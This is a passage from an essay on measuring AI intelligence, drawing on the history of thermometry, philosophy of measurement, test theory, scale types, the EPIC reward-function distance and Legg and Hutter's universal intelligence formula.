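Intelligence seems to be similar. Learning quickly, knowing a lot and succeeding at long tasks often go together in people, but none of them is obviously the essential part. An evaluator can measure the parts separately and report each under its own name, which is good practice but doesn't measure intelligence as a whole. Development specialists choosing a measure of poverty, by contrast, often first ask officials and the people affected which aspects matter for the measure's purpose.

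### No independent standard: the case of the thermometer

Even if evaluators agree on a definition and find a pool of tasks, they still need to know whether the scores rise and fall with the property they care about. They often cannot check this by comparing the scores with the property itself, because they have no direct way to measure it. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) traces how makers of early thermometers dealt with the same problem.

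To make a thermometer, early makers put a liquid in a glass tube, marked its level at the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100, and divided the space between into equal parts. Even the two marks were hard to set. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at a standard pressure turned out to be a steadier reference than boiling water.

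Thermometers containing different liquids still disagreed between the two fixed marks. NYU's lecture slides on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce Chang's comparison of three such thermometers, with each row giving their readings at a single temperature.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dividing a thermometer's tube into equal parts assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To check this, an experimenter would have had to plot the liquid's volume against its true temperature, which could only be found with a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement (from the Greek for "law"). We infer a quantity *X* that we can't observe from a quantity *Y* that we can, using a law *X* = *f*(*Y*), but we can't test the law without already knowing values of *X*.

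De Luc tried to get around this problem by calculation. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated the temperature of the mixture, and compared it with the thermometer readings. On a scale where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 with mercury, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. These results favored mercury, but the calculation assumed that a given amount of water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and nobody could test that without a thermometer. Critics had theories of heat on which the assumption was false. John Dalton concluded that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were colder.

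In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest requirement, that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another. He varied how he built each type and checked whether the readings changed. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354.0. Air thermometers, which use the pressure of trapped air, were much more consistent. Two filled with air at quite different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, and Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

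The only theory this test needs is what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has one definite value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath differ by six degrees, an experimenter can know that at least one is wrong without knowing how hot the bath is.

Regnault had not proved that air thermometers were right, since they might all have been wrong by the same amount. He was also lucky to get a clear result. Two types could each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or every type could have been inconsistent. His air thermometer also contained mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. Chang calls this way of working *epistemic iteration*. Scientists use imperfect standards to build better ones, then use the better ones to find errors in the old ones. Theoretical support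 came later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines and his work with James Joule connected it to real gas thermometers.

### What AI evaluators can borrow from Regnault

Evaluators can check their tests in much the same way. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark, CIFAR-10, as close as they could to the originals. The models' accuracy changed but their order stayed largely the same, so only the ranking met Regnault's standard. Other researchers have found that reordering the answer options can lower a model's score on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, much as a different kind of glass changed the reading of a mercury thermometer. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) discusses both results and adds that AI researchers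 have an advantage over psychologists, because they can give the same model many versions of a question, whereas a person would remember it from the first time.

A test that passes a consistency check may still consistently measure the wrong thing. This was less of a problem for Regnault than it is for AI evaluators, because the dispute over thermometers was about the spacing between readings. Mercury, alcohol and water all expand as they warm (water only above about 4°C), so thermometers nearly always agreed on which of two baths was hotter, and people could usually confirm the order by touch. AI tests often disagree about which of two models is better, and evaluators have no equivalent check that everyone trusts.

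AI also lacks a well-tested theory, comparable to thermodynamics, that defines intelligence and relates it to other quantities. And AI models, unlike heat, can change because of the tests used to measure them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers may train their models on similar material, or on the questions themselves, so a test that was consistent last year may no longer be.

### Is there a true value at all?

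Regnault assumed that each bath had a real temperature, but it is less clear that each model has a real amount of intelligence. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) raise the same question about concepts such as hospital quality and mild cognitive impairment, which may name something real or just be useful labels. The answer affects what operationalization error is and whether it exists.

**Operationalists** identify a concept with the operation that measures it. The view comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, so he had to decide what "pressure" meant when nothing could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are two concepts. They may share a name only for convenience,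 and only if their results agree wherever both methods work. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already applied a similar idea to the mind in 1923, writing that intelligence is what the tests test, which would leave no gap between intelligence and the score.

Bridgman meant this as a warning against using old words in new areas without checking that they still apply, and the warning fits AI fairly well. Few people still defend it as a theory of meaning. The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), is that it makes every measurement automatically valid, which would include the hospital's use of cost. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that the number of concepts would grow without end. Every new reasoning benchmark, for example, would create another kind of reasoning. Bridgman later admitted that his remark about synonyms went too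 far when taken out of context.

A milder version is still used as a research method. Edward Tolman defined a rat's hunger as the time since it was last fed, without denying that hunger is a feeling. A definition like this gives researchers something definite to work with, and they can revise it as they learn more.

Mussgnug argues that such definitions can also hide a poor fit between a target and its intended use. In 2015 Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used mobile-phone records from Rwanda to predict an index of household possessions, and described this as predicting poverty. Such indexes became the field's usual target, although development policymakers seldom rely on them. They are freely available and easier to predict from phone records or satellite images than income or consumption. But possessions change slowly, so the indexes are badly suited to frequent updates, the main selling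 point of such predictions. In Mussgnug's view, calling the index "poverty" hides this mismatch because a paper that predicts poverty sounds relevant to policy without further explanation.

Mussgnug offers two pieces of evidence that the habit is more than carelessness. It is most common where the index has the weakest connection to policy, and researchers who wanted to avoid a debate about the meaning of poverty could have written that they were predicting a wealth index. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since it rests on examples rather than a systematic count. Mussgnug doesn't accuse anyone of planning it, and a convenient word can serve researchers' interests even if they didn't choose it for that reason.

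**Realists** think the attribute exists whether or not anyone measures it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, say that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A correlation is not enough. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. By the same standard, a reasoning test is valid if models that reason better score higher because they reason better, not because they have seen more of the questions.

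Realists argue that scientific practice makes little sense unless measured quantities have true values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, they ask what "error" could mean without such values, and why quite different methods so often give similar results. Their view also allows operationalization error to be an error in the ordinary sense, a departure from a true value.

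Some composite scores are better called indexes than measurements, because the calculation creates the quantity instead of detecting it. Socioeconomic status, for example, is often calculated from income, education and neighborhood, but a person's status doesn't cause all three. The same may be true of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which combines ten separate abilities. Unless some general ability underlies all ten, the total has no single cause and no set of weights is the true one.

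The main difficulty with realism is that its definition doesn't help anyone apply it. The only way to check whether intelligence exists in AI models is to look at how they behave on tests and tasks, and that evidence is already in dispute. If intelligence is a *Ballung* concept, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores, and no test of it could be valid. A realist can answer that what makes a claim true is a separate question from how we find out whether it's true. That seems right, but evaluators mostly need help with finding out. Unlike psychologists, they can intervene on the suspected causes. For example, if giving all the models the same practice on a type of question removes the differences between their scores, those differences probably came from unequal practice.

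**Pragmatists** judge a measure by how well it serves its purpose. The statistician David Hand holds that most measurements partly represent something in the world and partly construct what they measure, in varying proportions. Measuring length is almost entirely representation. A consumer price index involves much more construction, because statisticians decide which items to include and how much each one counts. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which gives up to two points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and color. Few people would insist that the score measures a real quantity in the baby, but staff can use it to identify which babies need help.

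On this view, whether cost was the wrong measure depends on what the hospital used it for. This is a sensible way to think about many AI scores, including composite ones.

But a score can be useful without anyone knowing why, and then nobody can tell when it will stop being so. Suppose a benchmark has reliably predicted which model will help programmers most. If it did so by testing programming skill, it should keep working for new models. But it may have worked because the companies with the best models also had the most computing power, in which case it may fail as soon as a smaller company finds a method that needs less computing power. To tell these cases apart, the pragmatist has to ask what causes the scores, which is the realist's question. A score can also be useful to some people and not others. For example, it may help a company sell a model without helping the company's customers.

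The positions are partly compatible, because people may have to decide how to use a word and still refer to something real once they have decided. This seems to have happened with "temperature". It is not yet clear which decisions about how to use "intelligence" would make it refer to something real.

### Are human tests the wrong instruments?

Sühr and colleagues argue that treating an AI model's IQ test result as a measure of human intelligence is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the model is. Similarly, a reading of zero from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm would not mean the robot was dead, because a robot has no heartbeat to measure.

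They give two reasons why the scores may not carry over. First, psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, by giving it to a sample and checking that the answers vary together as the theory predicts, and a model doesn't belong to that population. Second, the trait itself may not apply to models. Theories of personality summarize how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and models may differ from one another in quite different ways.

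The first problem can be tested. In a simple model of a questionnaire, the answer to question *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it (the question's *loading*), *α*ᵢ is the expected answer when *ξ* is zero, and *ε*ᵢ is everything else. A test has *measurement invariance* if people and models with the same *ξ* have the same distribution of answers. Suppose an intelligence test asks for the meaning of a rare word. Few people of average reasoning ability know it, but a model that reasons no better may have learned it from a dictionary in its training data. The model's *α*ᵢ is then higher, so its score overstates its reasoning compared with a person's.

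Much of Sühr and colleagues' evidence comes from personality tests. Studies have reported that models' average scores resemble people's, but a model can easily match them by accident. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the middle. Many questionnaires also pair statements such as "I am talkative" with reverse-scored ones such as "I tend to be quiet". A model that answers 5 to both gets 5 for the first and 1 for the second, which averages to 3. Some models do repeat the same answer in this way. When researchers examined how the answers varied together, rather than their averages, the models' pattern did not match the human one.

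Critics also object to benchmarks that were never designed for people. The MMLU paper described the benchmark as a measure of knowledge acquired during training, but a later paper introducing a harder version described the original as a measure of general intelligence. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average rewards extra training in law far more than in chemistry, although there is no reason to think knowledge of law is a better sign of intelligence.

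Calling this an "ontological error" goes further than the evidence supports. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and a failed invariance check can mean either that the trait works differently in models or that the test is flawed. In Burden's example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, but dogs still have some intelligence, which other tests might detect. The mistake in such cases is drawing a conclusion without evidence, and the conclusion could still be true. A mismatch on personality questionnaires also doesn't show that there is one on arithmetic tests, where whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gives it.

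The best reply to their argument is that benchmarks can be useful without measuring a trait. Moritz Hardt, who studies machine-learning benchmarks, argues that they have driven progress because they rank models reliably, and that the rankings often hold on new data and related tasks. A reliable ranking may be all someone needs to choose between two models. Sühr and colleagues agree with much of this, but note that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. This rules out comparisons between models and people, and often between models from different companies.

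Their own proposal, to build new tests around traits specific to AI, has a difficulty that they acknowledge. Calibrating a test requires a population, and it isn't clear what the population of AI models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,500 people would. It's also unclear whether a single model should count as one test-taker or many, since changing its instructions can make it answer as a different character.

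## Why no distance between target and proxy is defined

An error is usually the difference between a measured value and the true value. If a thermometer reads 21.5 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, its error is 1.5 degrees. Operationalization error is not defined as a difference like this, so an evaluator cannot report that a reasoning test is 12 points away from reasoning.

Subtracting a proxy from its target requires two numbers on the same scale. In the hospital case, the proxy was in dollars and the better measure of need was a count of chronic conditions, and $5,000 minus four conditions is meaningless. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing patients with the same algorithm score, so their result was measured in numbers of chronic conditions. Intelligence has no such trusted second measure, and there may be no good reason to believe it has units.

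### The true score in classical test theory

Test statisticians do compare scores with a true value. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations implicitly assume this model, because they average an AI system's scores across questions and treat the average as its capability.

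In the standard version of the theory, a test-taker's "true score" is the average score they would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test, although the name suggests the amount of ability they really have. The true score is on the same scale as the test scores, since an average of percentages is a percentage. The errors average zero, as deviations from an average always do, and this holds for any test, including one with a faulty answer key or one that gives marks for long answers.

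Suppose *C* is a model's real level of reasoning. The whole error would then be

*X* − *C* = (*X* − *T*) + (*T* − *C*).

The first bracket is the random error and the second is the operationalization error. Error bars describe only the first bracket, however often the model takes the test. The subtraction in the second bracket is not yet defined, because *T* is a percentage of questions and nobody has specified a unit for *C*.

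Evaluators can make *T* more general by averaging over more than repetitions, such as different questions or graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) offers a framework for this called total evaluation error. It treats a reported score as one of many that the evaluator might have obtained with other questions, prompt wordings, settings or AI judges, and estimates how much each choice contributes to the variance.

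One demonstration used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model's responses are unsafe in any of 12 ways, such as encouraging self-harm or violent crime. Messing gave 36 of its prompts to four models and had three AI judges rate the responses. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt and a response.

| Source of variance in the average safety score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judges | 43.8% |
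| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording by itself | under 0.5% |

The judges account for almost three quarters of the variance, so an evaluator with a limited budget should add judges before adding prompt wordings. Moving from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each would reduce the standard error by 49 percent but cost nine times as much. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

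Messing says explicitly that the framework does not cover validity. A toxicity benchmark with no examples of coded hate speech would give a precise but incomplete result. Determining which judge is right requires outside evidence, such as human labels. If all three judges had made the same mistake about what counts as unsafe, they would have agreed more, and the estimated error would have been smaller.

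The same limit applies when Messing checks the error bars against a known "truth", because that truth is also on the test's own scale. One check was a simulation using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The true value was the average over the same three AI judges and five prompt wordings. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95 percent intervals from a single judge and wording contained that average only 78 percent of the time, so they were too narrow. The simulation did not address whether the average reflects a model's intelligence.

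### When numbers can represent a target

To calculate a distance, an evaluator would have to assign the target numbers separate from the proxy's. The *representational theory of measurement* explains when this is legitimate. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) starts with a set of objects and the relations between them that people can establish without numbers, such as one mineral scratching another or one rod sticking out beyond another when they lie side by side.

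The next step is to find a rule *f* that gives each object a number and preserves the relations. For minerals, it is enough that

*a* scratches *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*).

People can also lay two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. The numbers should preserve this relation too, so the number for the combined rod must be *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Usually more than one rule works, and the last step is to find out how the alternatives are related. Lengths in inches and in centimeters both preserve the order and sums of the rods' lengths, and multiplying by 2.54 converts inches to centimeters. Multiplication by a positive number is the only change that always preserves both. For minerals, any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. The changes that preserve all the relations are called *admissible transformations*, and they determine the type of scale. The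 psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the four best-known types in 1946. Most of the AI examples below come from Perrier (2025), *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | AI example | What the numbers tell you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabeling that gives different kinds different numbers | Code numbers for types of architecture | Whether two models are of the same kind |
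| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Places on a leaderboard | Which model is ahead |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | A capability score with an arbitrary zero | How one difference compares with another |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* positive | Training time or energy use | How many times as much |

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if no admissible transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. Suppose the temperature reached 100°F yesterday and 110°F today. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15. "Today was 10 percent hotter" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, and nothing about the weather makes either scale the right one. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95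 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics whose results stay the same under every legitimate numbering, as Hand explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). An average of ordinal numbers fails this test. Suppose one company's models rank first and fourth among four models, and a rival's rank second and third. If the four models are numbered 40, 30, 20 and 10 from best to worst, both companies average 25. With 90, 30, 20 and 10, the first company leads 50 to 25, and with 40, 39, 38 and 10, it trails 25 to 38.5. All three numberings fit the ranking, so the ranking alone can't show which company's models are better on average.

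Benchmark scores have the same problem. A score of 90 percent means twice as many correct answers as 45 percent, but that doesn't establish that it represents twice as much ability. Suppes and Zinnes compare psychological tests with a kitchen scale. A cook can trust the scale's pointer because someone has checked that its movements correspond to mass. Many psychological tests also give readings, but nobody has shown that the readings correspond to any underlying measurement. If a score is treated only as a count of correct answers, it measures that count perfectly and may still be useful for predicting success in college or at work, but it is no longer being used as a measure of an amount of ability.

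Evenly spaced marks on a scale don't establish equal differences in what it measures, either. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if people could only put masses in order, a spring scale with equal divisions would still provide only an order. Similarly, going from 60 to 70 percent on a test takes as many additional correct answers as going from 80 to 90 percent, but the two gains may not reflect equal improvements in reasoning.

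### Two proxies for one target

Suppose all anyone knows about the target is that AI system A ranks lowest, B in the middle and C highest. Benchmarks P and Q both rank the systems in this order but give B different scores. To find out which benchmark is closer to the target, an evaluator assigns each system a number for the target and adds up the differences between these numbers and each benchmark's scores.

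| | A | B | C | Total distance from P | Total distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark P | 60 | 70 | 90 | | |
| Benchmark Q | 60 | 85 | 90 | | |
| Target, first numbering | 60 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| Target, second numbering | 60 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 0 |

Under the first numbering, P is perfect and Q is off by 15 points. Under the second, it is the other way round. Both numberings are admissible because both keep the order, which is all the target determines. If B is numbered 77.5 instead, P and Q are equally far from the target. So there is no answer to which proxy is closer, and better data from P and Q wouldn't provide one.

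Other ways of calculating the distance have the same problem. Rescaling each set of numbers to run from 0 to 100 would put B at about 33 on P and 83 on Q, but B's place on the target could still be anywhere between 0 and 100. Ordinary correlation also depends on the spacing of the numbers. Under the first numbering, the target has a correlation of 1 with P and about 0.85 with Q, and under the second these figures swap.

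Adding a third benchmark wouldn't solve this problem. Carpentras and Quayle (2021), in *The Sensitivity of the Deffuant Model to Measurement Error*, explain why for opinion surveys. If a person's true opinion is *v*, a questionnaire without random noise gives *h*(*v*), where *h* is an unknown function that keeps the order but may stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. A second questionnaire gives *h*₂(*v*), which adds an equation but also another unknown function. To illustrate, they built two scales of trust in science from the same survey, with one of three questions in common. People who scored 6 on the first scale also averaged 6 on the second, but people who scored 10 on the first averaged only 7 on the second. The comparison shows that the scales are spaced differently, but not which, if either, is spaced correctly.

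The spacing between scores can greatly affect predictions made from them. Carpentras and Quayle fed distorted scores into a simulation of how opinions spread. Uneven spacing produced prediction errors of up to 80 percent, where 100 percent is the worst possible, while random noise produced at most 40 percent. A forecaster who extrapolates a benchmark trend to predict when AI will reach some level of ability similarly relies on the spacing between scores.

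If researchers settled the question by agreeing to use P's numbers, P would be at distance zero only because of that agreement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales rest on consensus and not on any ground truth. But the conventions behind Celsius and Fahrenheit set only the zero and the size of a degree, and they don't affect whether one rise in temperature is larger than another. An agreement to number the three systems 60, 70 and 90 would also determine how B's lead over A compares with C's lead over B, which is where P and Q differ.

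### When the target has no single order

The example assumed that the target at least puts all the systems in order. Perrier warns that this may not hold for AI capability, because one system may be better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose "at least as capable" means "at least as good at every task". By this definition, GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. But if one model is better at translation and another at planning, neither is at least as capable as the other, and they aren't equal either.

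Mathematicians call such an arrangement a *partial order*. Numbers can't fully represent it, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the translator scores 80 and the planner 75, the translator ranks higher by score but not on the target. Suppes and Zinnes mention partial orders as a case where measurement has no natural numerical form.

An evaluator could instead call one model more capable if it wins at most tasks. This can go wrong in another way. Suppose three models finish in these places:

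| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Translation | C | A | B |
| Planning | B | C | A |

Model A beats model B at coding and translation, B beats model C at coding and planning, and C beats A at translation and planning. If the model that wins at more of these tasks is the more capable one, no single score per model can represent capability, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

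Weighting the tasks always produces a single ranking, but the weights then become part of the definition of "capable". That may be exactly right for a particular job, but for general intelligence it leads back to the dispute over Hendrycks and colleagues' weights.

### Is the target a quantity?

Many people would say that reasoning ability comes in amounts, even if nobody knows how to measure them. If so, one numbering of A, B and C would reflect those amounts, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and the example would show only that we don't know which numbering is right.

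The psychologist Joel Michell objects to assuming that an attribute is a quantity. That is an empirical question, and he argues that psychologists who design tests have made no serious attempt to answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michell thinks a loose idea of measurement has disguised this neglect. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things "according to rules". By that definition any consistent scoring rule is a measurement, so a tester never has to ask whether the attribute has amounts.

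In the first half of the twentieth century, the physicist Norman Campbell had gone further, holding that fundamental measurement required something like laying rods end to end. Nobody can do that with sensations, so he concluded that people could rank their intensity but not measure it. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes accept that the classical models of physical measurement mostly don't suit psychology, but reject the conclusion that psychology can't measure anything scientifically. Part of their reason is *additive conjoint measurement*, a method that Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It can establish amounts from how two factors jointly produce a result, without joining anything together.

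For AI, the two factors could be the model and the difficulty of the questions, and the result could be the success rate. Suppose model B does as well on medium questions as model A does on easy ones. The improvement from A to B then exactly offsets the increase in difficulty from easy to medium. If model C also does as well on medium questions as B does on easy ones, the improvement from B to C offsets the same increase, so the two improvements are equal. An evaluator can therefore compare differences in ability without assuming that every percentage point of success rate represents the same amount of ability.

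Even rough knowledge of this kind could settle whether P or Q is the better proxy. Suppose an evaluator knew that the step from A to B was smaller than the step from B to C. If every numbering is rescaled to put A at 60 and C at 90, B must fall below 75. That is always closer to P's 70 than to Q's 85, so P is the better proxy under every numbering consistent with what the evaluator knows. B's exact place would still be uncertain with only three systems, but Suppes and Zinnes note that the order of the differences among 20 or more objects can determine the numbers quite closely, provided no gap is too large or too small compared with the others.

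The method is a test because it works only if the results have the right pattern. At a minimum, a model that is ahead on easy questions must also be ahead on hard ones. Jo and Wilson give a reason to doubt that AI models' results will fit this pattern. They cite evidence that the results shift systematically with wording, formatting and context, whereas the usual theories of human testing treat such deviations as random. If changing the format puts a different model ahead, the differences between models have no fixed size.

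Borsboom and Mellenbergh have replied to Michell that psychologists do test the assumption that an attribute is a quantity. Researchers adopt it as a hypothesis when they fit a statistical model such as item response theory, which infers ability and difficulty from the pattern of answers. If the data fit the model, that is indirect evidence for the hypothesis. This is a fair defense of researchers who check the fit, though a good fit supports all the model's assumptions together and not that one in particular. It doesn't apply to the many AI evaluators who average the marks without testing the assumption. Carpentras and Quayle report that even researchers who believe psychological attributes have true values agree that most existing data can't be used to find them.

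### A case where the distance exists

Reward functions show what it takes to define a distance properly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function assigns a number to each possible step, based on the starting state *s*, the action *a* and the resulting state *s*′. Designers may want to know how far the reward function they wrote, or learned from data, is from the one they intended. This is also a gap between a proxy and a target, but here both assign numbers to the same steps.

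Subtracting the proxy reward from the target reward would still be a mistake, because different rewards can favor the same behavior. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for reaching promising states and takes it back when the system leaves them. For example, a robot in a maze might gain a point for each step toward the exit and lose one for each step away. This changes the reward for almost every step but not the robot's best route.

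In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward function *R* to a standard form:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + average of [*γR*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)].

Here *γ* is the discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A* drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential shaping adds terms that cancel out, so two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two standard forms over a chosen range of steps and converts it to a distance:

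√((1 − *ρ*)/2).

Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so differences in scale disappear too. Suppose the intended function, in standard form, gives four equally common steps the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A proxy that gives them 0, 10, 20 and 30 is at distance 0. One that gives them 0, 1, 3 and 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with the intended function and a distance of about 0.32. A proxy that reverses the intended values is at the maximum distance of 1.

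Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance limits how much intended reward a system can lose by behaving in the best way for the proxy. The distance still depends on which steps the designer includes and how much each one counts. Although it is well defined, calculating it requires both reward functions, so a designer who has never managed to write down the intended one can't find out how far away the proxy is.

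EPIC removes the differences that admissible transformations make and compares what is left. For reward functions a lot is left, because the sizes of the rewards determine which trade-offs are worthwhile, such as whether to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. If the target only ranks systems, every increasing function is an admissible transformation, and removing the effects of all of them leaves only the ranking.

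### What order alone can show

Order is still enough to compare some proxies. The simplest method is to count the pairs of systems that the proxy puts in the wrong order. P and Q both get all three pairs right. A third benchmark that gave A 70, B 60 and C 90 would get one pair wrong by putting A ahead of B. It would be a worse guide to the order than P or Q, however anyone numbers the target. Kendall's tau, a common *rank correlation*, subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones and divides by the total, so P and Q score 1 and the third benchmark scores 1/3. Stevens's table of scales, which Wright discusses in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists rank-order correlation as the appropriate measure of association for ordinal data.

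This kind of agreement ignores spacing, so P and Q tie, although a buyer deciding whether B is worth twice the price of A would want to know whether P or Q has the spacing right. When the target is only a partial order, the evaluator can count only the pairs that the target ranks. If the target doesn't rank the translator against the planner, a proxy can't be right or wrong about which is more capable.

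To count the mistakes, an evaluator has to know the correct order of at least some pairs from a source other than the proxy. Ten systems make 45 pairs. Suppose experts are sure of the order of 30 pairs, and a benchmark agrees with them on 27. If the target orders all 45 pairs and the experts are right, the benchmark has between 3 and 18 pairs wrong, depending on the other 15.

The true agreement may well be lower than 90 percent, because experts are most likely to be sure when two systems are far apart, such as a leading model and one from three years earlier, and almost any benchmark gets those pairs right. People mostly want help with close pairs, where even the proxy's ranking may be uncertain. When Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, and allowed for differences in the software that runs them, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs of neighboring models.

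Treating systems with close scores as tied creates a different problem. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who can't hear any difference in loudness between tones *a* and *b* or between *b* and *c*, but finds *a* clearly louder than *c*. The same can happen with scores of 80, 82 and 84 if the evaluator ignores any difference under 3 points. The first two systems tie and so do the last two, but the third is ahead of the first, so the three can't share a rank.

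When evaluators don't know the target's order, another benchmark's ranking is not a reliable substitute, because two benchmarks with the same defect could agree on all 45 pairs.

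## Intelligence defined by a formula

Some researchers define intelligence with a formula that, in principle, gives every system a value. An evaluator can then ask how far a test score is from that value.

The best-known formula comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

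### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number, after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

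The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward |
| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
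| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |

The programs run on a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor). IQ tests reward the same preference. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good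 decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs, and two agents, a general learner and a program that only plays chess.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards pressing the same button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
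| Rewards alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.325** | **0.066** |

The chess program plays perfectly but scores low, because it can do only one thing and describing the rules of chess takes a relatively long program. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score low too.

### Why nobody can calculate it

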